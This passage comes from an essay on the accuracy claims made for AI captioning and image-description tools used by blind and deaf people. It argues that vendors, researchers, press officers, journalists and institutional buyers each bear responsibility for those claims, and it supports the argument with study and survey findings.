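Vendors bear the most responsibility because they profit from the claims and are best placed to know how their products fail. Hanuschock and Silverman recommend that developers give users realistic expectations, particularly about transport safety and reading medical information. Google's label "strictly for low-stakes communication", which Glenn put in his headline, shows that a company can state a limit plainly and still release the product. But warnings have only modest effects, so vendors should also make mistakes easier to notice. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes ImageExplorer, a tool that lets blind people explore a picture by touch, in layers. Using it made them more sceptical of the AI's errors than reading a caption did.

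Researchers choose what to measure, even though they can't control what others write about their work. Most studies in this field report the error rate, e, but very few report how many of those errors users catch, d. A study that measured d for blind or deaf users would be more useful to them than another comparison with sighted or hearing people. Researchers could also follow Somil and colleagues in reporting dangerous errors separately from harmless ones.

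Press officers only need to name the test and the kind of people it involved next to the claim. Exaggerated news often follows an exaggerated press release, so this small change could reach many readers. Journalists usually have less time and information. They can't fairly be expected to repeat an experiment, but they can ask who took the photographs or whose voices were on the recordings.

The employers, hospitals and public bodies that buy these systems are often misled themselves, but they still have a responsibility because they choose on behalf of other people, don't suffer from the mistakes, and can test a product before relying on it. Advertising law does little to make them test, since it mostly concerns the seller. One participant in the American survey suggested testing captions on people with different kinds of speech, publishing the results and disqualifying any product that did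 badly for some of them. A large buyer could already require this in its contracts.

RNID argues that deaf people are best placed to decide whether remote interpreting suits their own jobs, and the same should apply to captions. An employer could keep the human captioner for a month, run the software alongside, and let the deaf employee choose. Most would probably keep the captioner, since 64% of all caption users in the American survey, and 67% of the disabled ones, thought human captions were better. But some might well choose the software, since 22% of all users thought the two were equally good and 14% preferred the AI.
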